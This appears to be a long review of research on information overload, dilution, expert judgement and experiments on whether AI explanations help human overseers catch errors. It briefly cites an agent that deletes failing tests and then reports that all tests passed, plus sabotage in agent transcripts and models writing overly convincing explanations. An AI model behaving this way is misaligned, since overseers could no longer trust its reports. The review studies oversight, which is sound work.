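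Naresh Malhotra tried a better design in *Information Load and Consumer Decision Making* (1982), in which people chose among houses. He found signs of overload when they had ten or more houses to compare, or 15 or more facts about each. Kevin Lane Keller and Richard Staelin then separated the quantity of information from its quality in *Effects of Quality and Quantity of Information on Decision Effectiveness* (1987). They concluded that better information improved decisions, while more information of the same average quality made them worse. But *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models* (1989) showed that their statistical method could have produced similar results even if consumers had an unlimited ability to process information.

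Grether and Wilde (1984), in *Consumer Choice and Information*, also found little overload. Their participants were good at ignoring irrelevant attributes, and the quality of their choices depended on how many attributes mattered to them. Weak signs of overload appeared only when many attributes mattered and participants had information on all of them. Jacoby himself concluded in *Perspectives on Information Overload* (1984) that consumers can be overloaded but generally will not be, because they stop looking after a few facts.

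That defence is less useful to an overseer, who may have to read the whole file or may not know which parts she can skip. Time matters too. In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Information Load on Decision Quality* (1992), Minhi Hahn, Robert Lawson and Young Gyu Lee varied both the amount of information and the time available. More information improved decisions when there was no time pressure, but under time pressure decision quality rose and then fell as information increased. This fits the prediction that people with more time can use more material. It also suggests that setting a fixed length for reports would be a mistake, because the right length depends on how much time the reader has.

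*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of AI assistance, still cites Eppler and Mengis for the claim that accuracy falls once the amount of information passes a threshold. In the study's own experiment, 134 industrial decision-makers completed three increasingly complex tasks using either a dashboard or a conversational assistant based on a language model. The assistant made the work feel less demanding and sped up the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex, and neither interface was consistently more accurate. Making an overseer's work feel easier may therefore do little to improve her decisions.

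### Too many options

Choice overload is a related idea about having too many options rather than too many facts. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper made it famous with *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), for which they set up a tasting booth in a food shop. About 30 per cent of the customers who stopped at a display of six jams went on to buy one, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at one of 24.

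Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd failed to find the effect in their own experiments, including one with jam. They then pooled 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with about 5,000 participants, in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010). The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero, but results varied widely, with more options hurting in some experiments and helping in others.

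In *Choice Overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for a pattern in this variation, using 99 observations from about 7,200 participants. They found that large sets of options cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people do not know what they want, and when they have to choose instead of browse. Large sets could therefore do real harm in some conditions even though the average effect is near zero. These patterns may not hold up in new experiments, however, because the researchers found them by sorting finished experiments by their features.

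For overseers, these meta-analyses are mostly a warning about the evidence. A striking result from one shop became common knowledge before anyone had checked how general it was, and much the same happened with the inverted U. The meta-analyses are less useful for understanding errors, because most of the experiments measured whether people chose, what they bought or how satisfied they were. Choosing a jam is a matter of preference, so the choice can't be wrong in the way that a false statement in a safety report is.

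### Irrelevant facts weaken relevant ones

Extra material can also do harm through the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details make people give less weight to relevant ones. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley asked people to make predictions about individuals, such as how likely a client was to abuse a child, from relevant facts. Other participants received the same facts mixed with irrelevant details and made less extreme predictions, even though those details did not point the other way.

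A person who follows the rules of probability would ignore such details. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is unsafe. She then learns that it failed a test that unsafe systems are eight times as likely to fail as safe ones, so her estimate should rise to 47 per cent. Three further facts, each as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, should not change that estimate. But if she averages the strengths of the four facts instead of adding them, she arrives at only 16 per cent, because the geometric mean of their likelihood ratios (8, 1, 1 and 1) is about 1.7. Real people may not average this completely, but any tendency to do so means that irrelevant facts can weaken the effect of a warning.

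One explanation is that people assume, as they would in conversation, that each fact is mentioned for a reason. Philip Tetlock, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Boettger tested this in a 1996 paper subtitled *Judgmental Bias, Conversational Convention, or a Bit of Both?* They found that the effect depended partly on whether participants had reason to think the facts were relevant. Telling an overseer that software compiled a file automatically might therefore help her disregard irrelevant details, whereas a report that looks carefully edited would make her more likely to rely on them.

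Holding people accountable for their judgements can make those judgements worse. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict students' grades from their study habits, with or without irrelevant details. The irrelevant details diluted the effect of study habits on the predictions more when participants expected to justify them to someone else. These participants apparently tried harder to use all the information they had, including the irrelevant details.

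Auditors are a closer match for AI overseers, since their job is to find problems in a large body of mostly sound records. In *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (1992), Karl Hackenbrack asked professional auditors to assess the risk of fraud at a client. Irrelevant facts about the client made their assessments less extreme, as they had with Nisbett's participants.

Later tests on auditors complicated the picture:

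- Vicky Hoffman and James Patton (1997) also found dilution, but accountability did not make it worse. It made the auditors more cautious, so they rated the risk of fraud higher.
- Steven Glover (1997) found that time pressure reduced dilution, presumably because auditors in a hurry dropped the irrelevant facts first.
- Sandra Shelton (1999) asked auditors whether a company was likely to stay in business. Irrelevant evidence influenced less experienced auditors but not managers and partners.
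- William Waller and Mark Zimbelman (2003) found signs of dilution in the records of real audits.

Glover's result seems to contradict the finding that time pressure brings on overload. The difference may lie in how easily readers can recognise irrelevant information. Time pressure helps if they can spot it at a glance and skip it, but hurts if they have to read it closely to tell that it is irrelevant. Long agent transcripts usually require close reading, because a harmful command can look like the routine ones around it.

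Dilution is not universal either. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Ellen Peters and Myron Rothbart (2000) showed that details that make a person seem more typical of a group can strengthen a judgement even though they are no evidence for it. Similarly, a fault report padded with details typical of dangerous systems might cause more alarm than the fault deserves.

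Where dilution does occur, padding a file has much the same effect as making it obscure. It helps the developer if the overseer approves by default, because a bad test result then has less influence on the overseer, but it hurts the developer if the overseer refuses until convinced, because the favourable evidence has less influence.

### How experts use information

James Shanteau reviewed studies of auditors, nurses and other professionals in *How Much Information Does an Expert Use? Is It Relevant?* (1992). Experts often used no more pieces of information than novices in making their judgements, and sometimes fewer. They chose different pieces because they were better at telling what was relevant to the case. Shelton's study of auditors fits this account, since the managers and partners had the same file as their juniors and were better at disregarding part of it.

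The number of facts an expert uses also depends on how researchers measure it. In work by Shanteau and Ruth Phelps, expert pig judges used around ten characteristics when the experimenters described animals on paper and varied each characteristic separately. When the judges worked from photographs, far fewer characteristics seemed to matter. The characteristics are correlated in real pigs, so a few can stand in for the rest.

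Experts may not know which information they are using. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which stock market analysts predicted the price growth of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed each factor. Statistical models fitted to their predictions described their method more accurately than their own explanations did. Experts generally overestimate the influence of minor factors on their decisions and underestimate the influence of a few major ones. Asking experienced reviewers which parts of a system card they rely on will therefore give a less accurate answer than removing parts and seeing whether their verdicts change.

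The same chapter reports research in which medical students who aimed to collect information thoroughly made less accurate diagnoses than average, while forming explicit hypotheses seemed to make the search more efficient. The students chose their own strategies, so weaker students may have preferred to collect everything. Still, the result supports giving an overseer a specific question to answer before she opens the log, such as whether the agent accessed files outside its task.

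In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain stable signs of what is going to happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly, yet they agreed on both conditions. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet them, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not, however confident they feel. A person can also be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another.

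A rater who regularly sees answers with known faults, and learns immediately which ones she missed, could develop reliable intuitions about those faults. An auditor who checks transcripts for sabotage but almost never sees a real case would need planted examples to do the same. A release committee has even less chance to learn because it makes only a handful of decisions. New models also make it harder to learn from experience. If one model hedges whenever it is guessing, its overseers can learn to treat hedging as a sign of a guess, but that experience will mislead them if the next model guesses in a confident tone.

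### When another document changes the answer

Experiments in which every fact is a weak hint underestimate how much additional material can help someone check completed work. The handicappers were predicting races from past performance, so most of the uncertainty remained however many variables they received. But an agent's log may contain a line showing that the agent deleted the failing tests before reporting that all tests had passed, and an overseer who finds that line doesn't have to weigh it against other evidence.

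Similarly, according to the Center for the Study of Intelligence, more detail on factors the analyst has already considered, or information on factors with little influence, raises confidence but hardly improves accuracy. Information helps when it corrects the value of an important factor or changes the analyst's understanding of which factors are important. Accuracy depends mostly on complete and correct data in tasks such as assessing whether a military division is ready for combat, where analysts broadly agree on the procedure. It depends far more on the analyst's starting assumptions when judging where a foreign government's politics are heading.

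Checking whether an agent stayed within its permissions resembles the military case, because the rules are written down and a reviewer with a complete log can settle the question. Deciding whether a new model will behave safely after release is closer to the political case. There is no agreed method for combining the evidence, and a reviewer with a mistaken idea of how models fail could read another hundred pages of test results without correcting it. The laboratory findings on confidence are most worrying for release decisions, for which developers also produce the longest documents.

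The documents are also far longer than the material in these experiments. Slovic's handicappers had at most 40 facts per horse, and they had chosen the facts themselves. The experiments, including those on choices among detergents, don't provide a reliable estimate of where accuracy would start to fall for someone reading a system card of several hundred pages.

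## Experiments that add explanations to AI advice

Unlike the facts in those laboratory studies, an AI's explanation comes with a recommendation and usually supports it. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers give everyone the same AI recommendation, show only some people the explanation, and compare the two groups' decisions. In most experiments from before 2025, the AI was a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as positive and negative reviews. As an explanation, the program often highlighted the words or parts of an image that had most influenced its verdict, and it seldom gave a written argument.

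### Explanations that increased acceptance

Early experiments often found that people made more accurate decisions when the AI's advice came with an explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared eight such results and found that in each case the AI alone would have been more accurate than the person with the AI. The first three rows below come from their comparison, and the last from their own experiment.

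| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Judging whether a beer review is positive | 82% | 84% | 88% |

When an AI is much more accurate than people, they become more accurate by agreeing with it more often, so an explanation that made them less critical would look helpful. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law school questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence,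 and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short arguments for the law school questions. One of the researchers wrote these arguments or condensed them from a study guide, because no software could then produce reasonable ones.

In all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. On beer reviews, people scored 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that the overall scores do not show.

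Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw its explanation were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could recognise these errors without help, and everyone learned after each answer whether it was right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people trusted the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes, but could not rule out other differences between the tasks as the cause.

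They also tried two improvements. The first was an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for only the AI's preferred answer when the AI was confident, and for its second choice as well when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation is of limited use to people who can't work out the right answer themselves. The second improvement replaced the software's highlights with phrases picked by a person. This made no significant difference either, so poor highlighting can't be the only reason the explanations failed.

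### Explanations that made checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people choose whether to over-rely on AI by weighing effort against benefits. They can accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking worthwhile when it would otherwise be too much work.

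Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer is worth ten minutes of effort to the participant. A reliable check is then worth up to two minutes. If she can solve a small maze in half a minute, she will check the AI's answer with or without an explanation. If a large maze takes four minutes, she will accept the answer unchecked, unless the AI draws a path that she can follow in one minute. She will still not check it if the AI gives written directions that take three minutes to follow. But if a correct answer is worth 25 minutes to her, a check is worth up to five, and she will solve the large maze even without an explanation.

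Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account on 731 crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time in most of the experiments. Its explanation was usually a highlighted path from the start to the exit it recommended. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
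| Size of the maze | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones |
| Form of the explanation | 340, half of them from the first experiment | A drawn path led to less over-reliance than a written list of turns, which was no better than no explanation |
| How visible the error was | 286, of whom 31 were new | When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer |
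| Bonus for each correct answer | 114 | People over-relied less for 50 cents than for one cent |
| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a drawn path than for a written one |

The results for maze size and written directions closely match the account, and the researchers had registered those predictions in advance. Their registered prediction that the path would also help in medium mazes failed, because the estimate was in the predicted direction but too uncertain to count as support. The result for the blue path is weaker evidence because it comes from 15 people who each saw about three wrong answers. The software that turned the path blue also had information that the AI had made a mistake, and in real use such software could simply reject the answer.

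A bigger limitation is that anyone who followed the path in the explanation would know whether to accept the answer, because a path to a wrong exit always crossed a wall and a path to the right exit never did. Highlighted words in a review don't let a reader check the answer this way. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to such explanations, or to work with higher stakes than a maze.

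They suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because the reviews were too easy for an explanation to save effort, while the arguments about law school questions were too hard to follow. This could explain why the explanations did not reduce over-reliance, but not why they increased it. To increase it, the explanations must also have made wrong answers more convincing. A list of turns can't do this because it gives no reason to believe that the route is open. In the maze experiments, over-reliance was about the same with these lists as with no explanation. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because the effort of checking affects whether people look for an error, and the persuasiveness of the explanation affects what they believe if they don't look.

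### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, uses AI agents to search for new experiments and extract their results, and covers only generative AI, such as language models. Both papers measure differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

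| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Human and AI together, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human and AI together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 results |
| Experiments with explanations, against those without | No significant difference | Larger gain over people alone |

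The average loss against the better party has thus persisted with newer AI, in an almost entirely different set of experiments. But that average covers very different tasks. In the 2024 data, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still below the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

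Their conclusion from the 2024 result, that researchers might give less attention to explanations, goes further than the evidence allows. The analysis compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two groups also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It also grouped drawn paths, heat maps and highlighted words together, and it measured overall performance rather than how many of the AI's errors people caught.

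In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone. This more favourable result is also hard to interpret, because deference would produce the same gain if the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. Vaccaro and colleagues call their comparisons between types of experiment exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their audits of the AI agents' work were also small, covering 30 papers for each stage.

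An employer therefore cannot learn from either meta-analysis whether explanations help overseers catch errors. The average loss is also not enough reason to remove the overseer because, as the 2024 paper points out, a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents rare and very harmful mistakes.

Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 experiments is more relevant because it includes only studies that measured appropriate reliance directly. Researchers tried to improve it with explanations and other changes to how people received advice. Seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. These counts ignore the size of each study, but they give no reason to expect that an explanation will usually help.

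### Doctors and other professionals

Professionals know more than crowd workers and might be better at noticing when an explanation makes no sense. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. They read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80 years old. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

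Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps highlighted features unrelated to the disease, which should have revealed the model's bias. Yet when clinicians used the biased model, those who saw the heat maps did only 2.3 points better than those who did not (95 per cent interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). This differs from what Bansal and colleagues found. The heat maps neither clearly made clinicians more accepting of bad advice nor reliably protected them from it.

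*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation, but the second gain was not statistically significant. They always saw the explanation after the prediction, so some may already have made up their minds. The reviewers judged only eight studies, about one in six, to have a low risk of bias. One of these was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness, but a survey can't show whether heat maps would improve their diagnoses.

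Some clinical experiments cannot detect over-reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the diagnostic advice was correct, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The reported improvement in accuracy may be real, but the experiment did not test how the same explanations affect judgement when the AI is wrong.

Outside medicine, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox* (2025), by a Harvard-led team under Jacqueline Lane, studied the screening of early-stage innovations. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation to pass or reject a proposal, and some also read a rationale written by a language model. Evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as the AI recommended, and the effect was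 strongest when it recommended rejection. Those who read rationales agreed with the AI more often than those who saw only its recommendation.

Lane and colleagues compared these decisions with in-depth evaluations by experts, which are a less certain standard than the exit of a maze because they are themselves judgements about the future. Both groups with AI help screened better than the group without it, but the group given rationales did no better than the group given only recommendations. The researchers warn that the rationales may have led evaluators to reject more proposals with high potential. This kind of error is hard to notice in ordinary use, because organisations seldom learn what became of the proposals they turned down.

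### Why the results differ

An explanation can save more effort when the task is hard, but only if judging the explanation is easier than doing the task. Checking the path drawn through a large maze was easier than solving the maze. Judging an argument about a law school question takes much the same skill as answering the question. A heat map is somewhere in between because it shows a doctor where to look, but she still has to decide whether the bright patch on the X-ray is pneumonia.

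The effect of an explanation on people's accuracy also depends on how accurate the AI is. If an explanation changed people's behaviour as it changed the overseer's in the opening example, their overall accuracy would rise by about five points with the AI that judged the reviews but fall by almost three with the less accurate AI that answered the law school questions. Two research teams could therefore observe the same behaviour and publish opposite conclusions about explanations.

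An explanation helps people catch errors mainly when it looks different if the AI is wrong. In the maze task, the path shown for a wrong answer went through a wall, and people used this clue once the maze was hard enough to make it worthwhile. The biased model's heat maps also looked different, but only to people who knew what a sound heat map should highlight and thought to compare. A rationale for rejecting a proposal can read equally well whether or not the proposal deserved rejection.

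Only the maze experiments varied task difficulty and the form of the explanation while keeping the rest of the set-up much the same. The other contrasts come from comparing separate studies, which also differed in their participants, incentives and feedback. A stronger test would vary whether professionals can check the explanations they are given, while keeping the cases and AI errors the same. It would also report the share of errors caught separately from overall accuracy.

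## Experiments on the length, form and sources of language-model explanations

Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, in whatever length and form an experimenter requests. Researchers can therefore test questions they could not test with heat maps and highlighted words, such as whether a long explanation of the same answer is better than a short one, or whether an explanation should include reasons to doubt the answer. Most of these experiments use questions that participants struggle to answer on their own, so participants have to judge the answer largely by the accompanying text.

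### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of explanation length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In one experiment, 179 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some of the questions were trivia and others were multiple-choice questions of up to professional level. The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only the model's confidence in its answer, for example that it was somewhat sure the answer was B.

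People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The Bayes factor for long compared with short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it did not. The Bayes factor for short explanations compared with none was over 100.

Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. People scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the nine-word statements. The data were about four times as probable if there was no true difference between the two as if there was one.

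Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people skimmed the text and took its length as a sign of quality. Information overload is an unlikely cause, since most people can read 115 words in half a minute. The pattern resembles the one in Oskamp's case-file experiment, except that his judges received new facts, while these participants received more argument for an answer the model had already given.

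The low scores partly reflect the experiment's design. Each explanation described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, but the researchers varied this wording regardless of how sure the model was, which must have misled people in all three length conditions. In a separate experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and scored 59 to 60 per cent. The internal probabilities that the models assigned to their possible answers, which users normally never see, separated right answers from wrong ones far better, with a score of 75 to 78 per cent. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the answers than others.

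The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may write explanations that are more reliable or more convincing. The experiment also tested a narrow range of lengths. It is good evidence that a paragraph of explanation can raise confidence without improving judgement, but it can't show how ten pages would affect an overseer.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may write overly convincing explanations because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer detailed answers. If so, raters who reward long explanations are training models to write text that will make later overseers overconfident.

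### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

A reasoning trace is usually much longer than an ordinary explanation, but it may also contain expressions of doubt, fresh starts and contradictions, which a reader could take as warnings that the answer may be wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces with other kinds of explanation on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow some of the reasoning but would rarely be able to solve the problems themselves.

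Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace from the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might not. Different models wrote the summaries and the arguments.

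The last column below shows discrimination, calculated from the acceptance rates using the formula from signal detection theory. A value of zero means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Material | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
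| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They were as accurate as people who saw two-sided explanations. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations improve discrimination. Summaries and two-sided explanations both led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though summaries had a smaller effect. Palod and colleagues describe two-sided explanations as the only condition with both effects. One-sided arguments come closest to being "persuasive but not informative",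 because they increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though by more for the right ones.

The experiment is also too small to rank these formats. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if those judgements were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 14 percentage points, twice the apparent benefit of two-sided explanations in catching errors. The margin for overall accuracy is about 10 points, more than the gap between the best and worst conditions. Traces and one-sided arguments each increased acceptance of right answers by slightly more than the margin of error, and no other difference exceeded its margin. At most, the data show that these two formats make people more willing to accept right answers. Their effect on wrong answers remains uncertain.

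If the differences are real, the choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm an error does. Suppose people judged 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, and accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would accept 54 wrong answers and reject 225 right ones with traces, compared with 47 and 291 with two-sided explanations. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the AI were right half the time, as it was in the experiment, the two-sided explanation would be better if accepting a wrong answer did at least about as much harm as rejecting a right one.

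Two-sided explanations also have a weakness, because the model has to argue against every answer, including correct ones. In one of the experiment's examples, the model had correctly evaluated an integral. Its reasons for doubt were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half or make a sign error, but none of these mistakes had occurred. The list helps readers who can check for these mistakes, but others learn only that such mistakes are possible.

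Participants' ratings of their own knowledge partly fit this account. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 47 per cent with the answer alone and 64 per cent with a two-sided explanation. Among those who said they could not solve it, accuracy rose less, from 47 to 57 per cent, and was slightly higher with traces, at 59 per cent. People who said they knew the answer immediately were most accurate with no explanation, at 80 per cent, and only 62 per cent accurate with the two-sided one. Some of these subgroups were probably very small, so the last result especially could be due to chance.

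The idea of explaining both sides predates reasoning traces. Chenglei Si and colleagues tested it in a 2023 fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, and Palod and colleagues modelled their two-sided condition on that study. The 2023 study was also small, with 16 people per condition. A two-sided explanation differs from a debate between models, in which each side can answer the other's arguments.

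### Preferred formats and useful formats

Developers cannot reliably find out which material helps overseers by asking them. Palod and colleagues asked participants after each question whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One-sided arguments were rated helpful most often, in 83 per cent of responses, although a different model had written them after the AI answered and they contained no record of its reasoning. Full traces were rated helpful least often, in 57 per cent.

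People also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, and 56 per cent of their judgements were right. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted only 36 per cent of the answers, and 67 per cent of their judgements were right, because most of those answers were wrong. A trace that is hard to follow may therefore be a useful sign that the model's answer is wrong, and a tidy summary would remove that sign. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

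Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared people's preferences with their performance more directly. They used GPT-5 to write six versions of the reasoning for each problem and planted a single error in some of them. The 50 participants, recruited in classes at the researchers' university, had to say which step, if any, contained the error, and later chose the format they preferred overall.

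| Format | Preferred by | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| One of several attempts, with the share that agreed | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
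| Answer first, with little reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The remaining participants saw no difference between the formats. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was much worse than plain steps for locating errors. This may be because readers have to check the execution against the plan as well as checking each step. Even with explicit structure, participants agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer, and agreement was weakest for the template format.

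Participants only slightly preferred the plan format, although Lim and colleagues emphasise the mismatch between preference and performance. The plan format received 13 votes, while plain steps and subproblems received 11 each. People located errors in subproblems almost as well as in plain steps. Subproblems also received the most votes for making errors easiest to locate, so participants' opinions on that point were not far from the truth. The higher false-alarm rate for subproblems is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study and the reasoning in many cases did contain an error. The difference from plain steps is probably about three false alarms.

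The set-up also made errors easier to find than they would be in ordinary work. Participants saw the same problem solved in six ways, so anyone who had read a correct version could recognise a wrong number in a later one. More importantly, the reasoning had fewer than four steps on average. A model working on a hard problem may write hundreds of steps, and plain prose of that length could be almost impossible to search. Headings, plans and subproblems might then be worth including, because they would show the overseer where to look. The experiment therefore supports plain steps for short reasoning but does not show which format is best for long reasoning.

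### Missing steps

Lim and colleagues planted wrong calculations and false premises, which a careful reader could point to on the page. Reasoning can also go wrong by leaving something out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI-written moral judgement about a situation shown in a picture and described in text. Some of the explanations were sound, and others had one of three planted faults: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

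| Explanation | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

In sound explanations, 15.5 per cent of people saw an error. A missing step raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, less than half as much as either of the other faults. Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. This is a problem for the economic theory of disclosure, in which readers are protected only if they notice what an author has withheld.

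Some of these omissions may not have been serious faults. People routinely leave out steps that their audience can supply, and it is often debatable which premises a moral argument needs to state. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought some missing steps too obvious to mention. An omission would be more clearly a fault to an auditor if, for example, a test report described only nine of ten required tests.

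People who missed a planted error relied on the explanation almost as if it were sound. Their agreement with the AI's verdict averaged 4.1 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among people who read sound explanations and 3.3 among those who reported the error. Noticing an error may make people doubt the verdict, but people who already disagree with it may also look harder for errors. Either way, an overseer who agrees with a conclusion is less likely to find the fault in the argument for it.

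Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six current models and found that omissions were the most common fault. An AI judge did most of this classification, and AI models in the same study were worse at detecting omissions than other errors. A model detected 31 per cent of the omissions when asked to look for errors in general and 90 per cent when the request specifically mentioned missing premises, but the specific request also led it to flag half of the sound explanations. The study did not test whether a more specific request has the same effect on people.

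### Sources and contradictions

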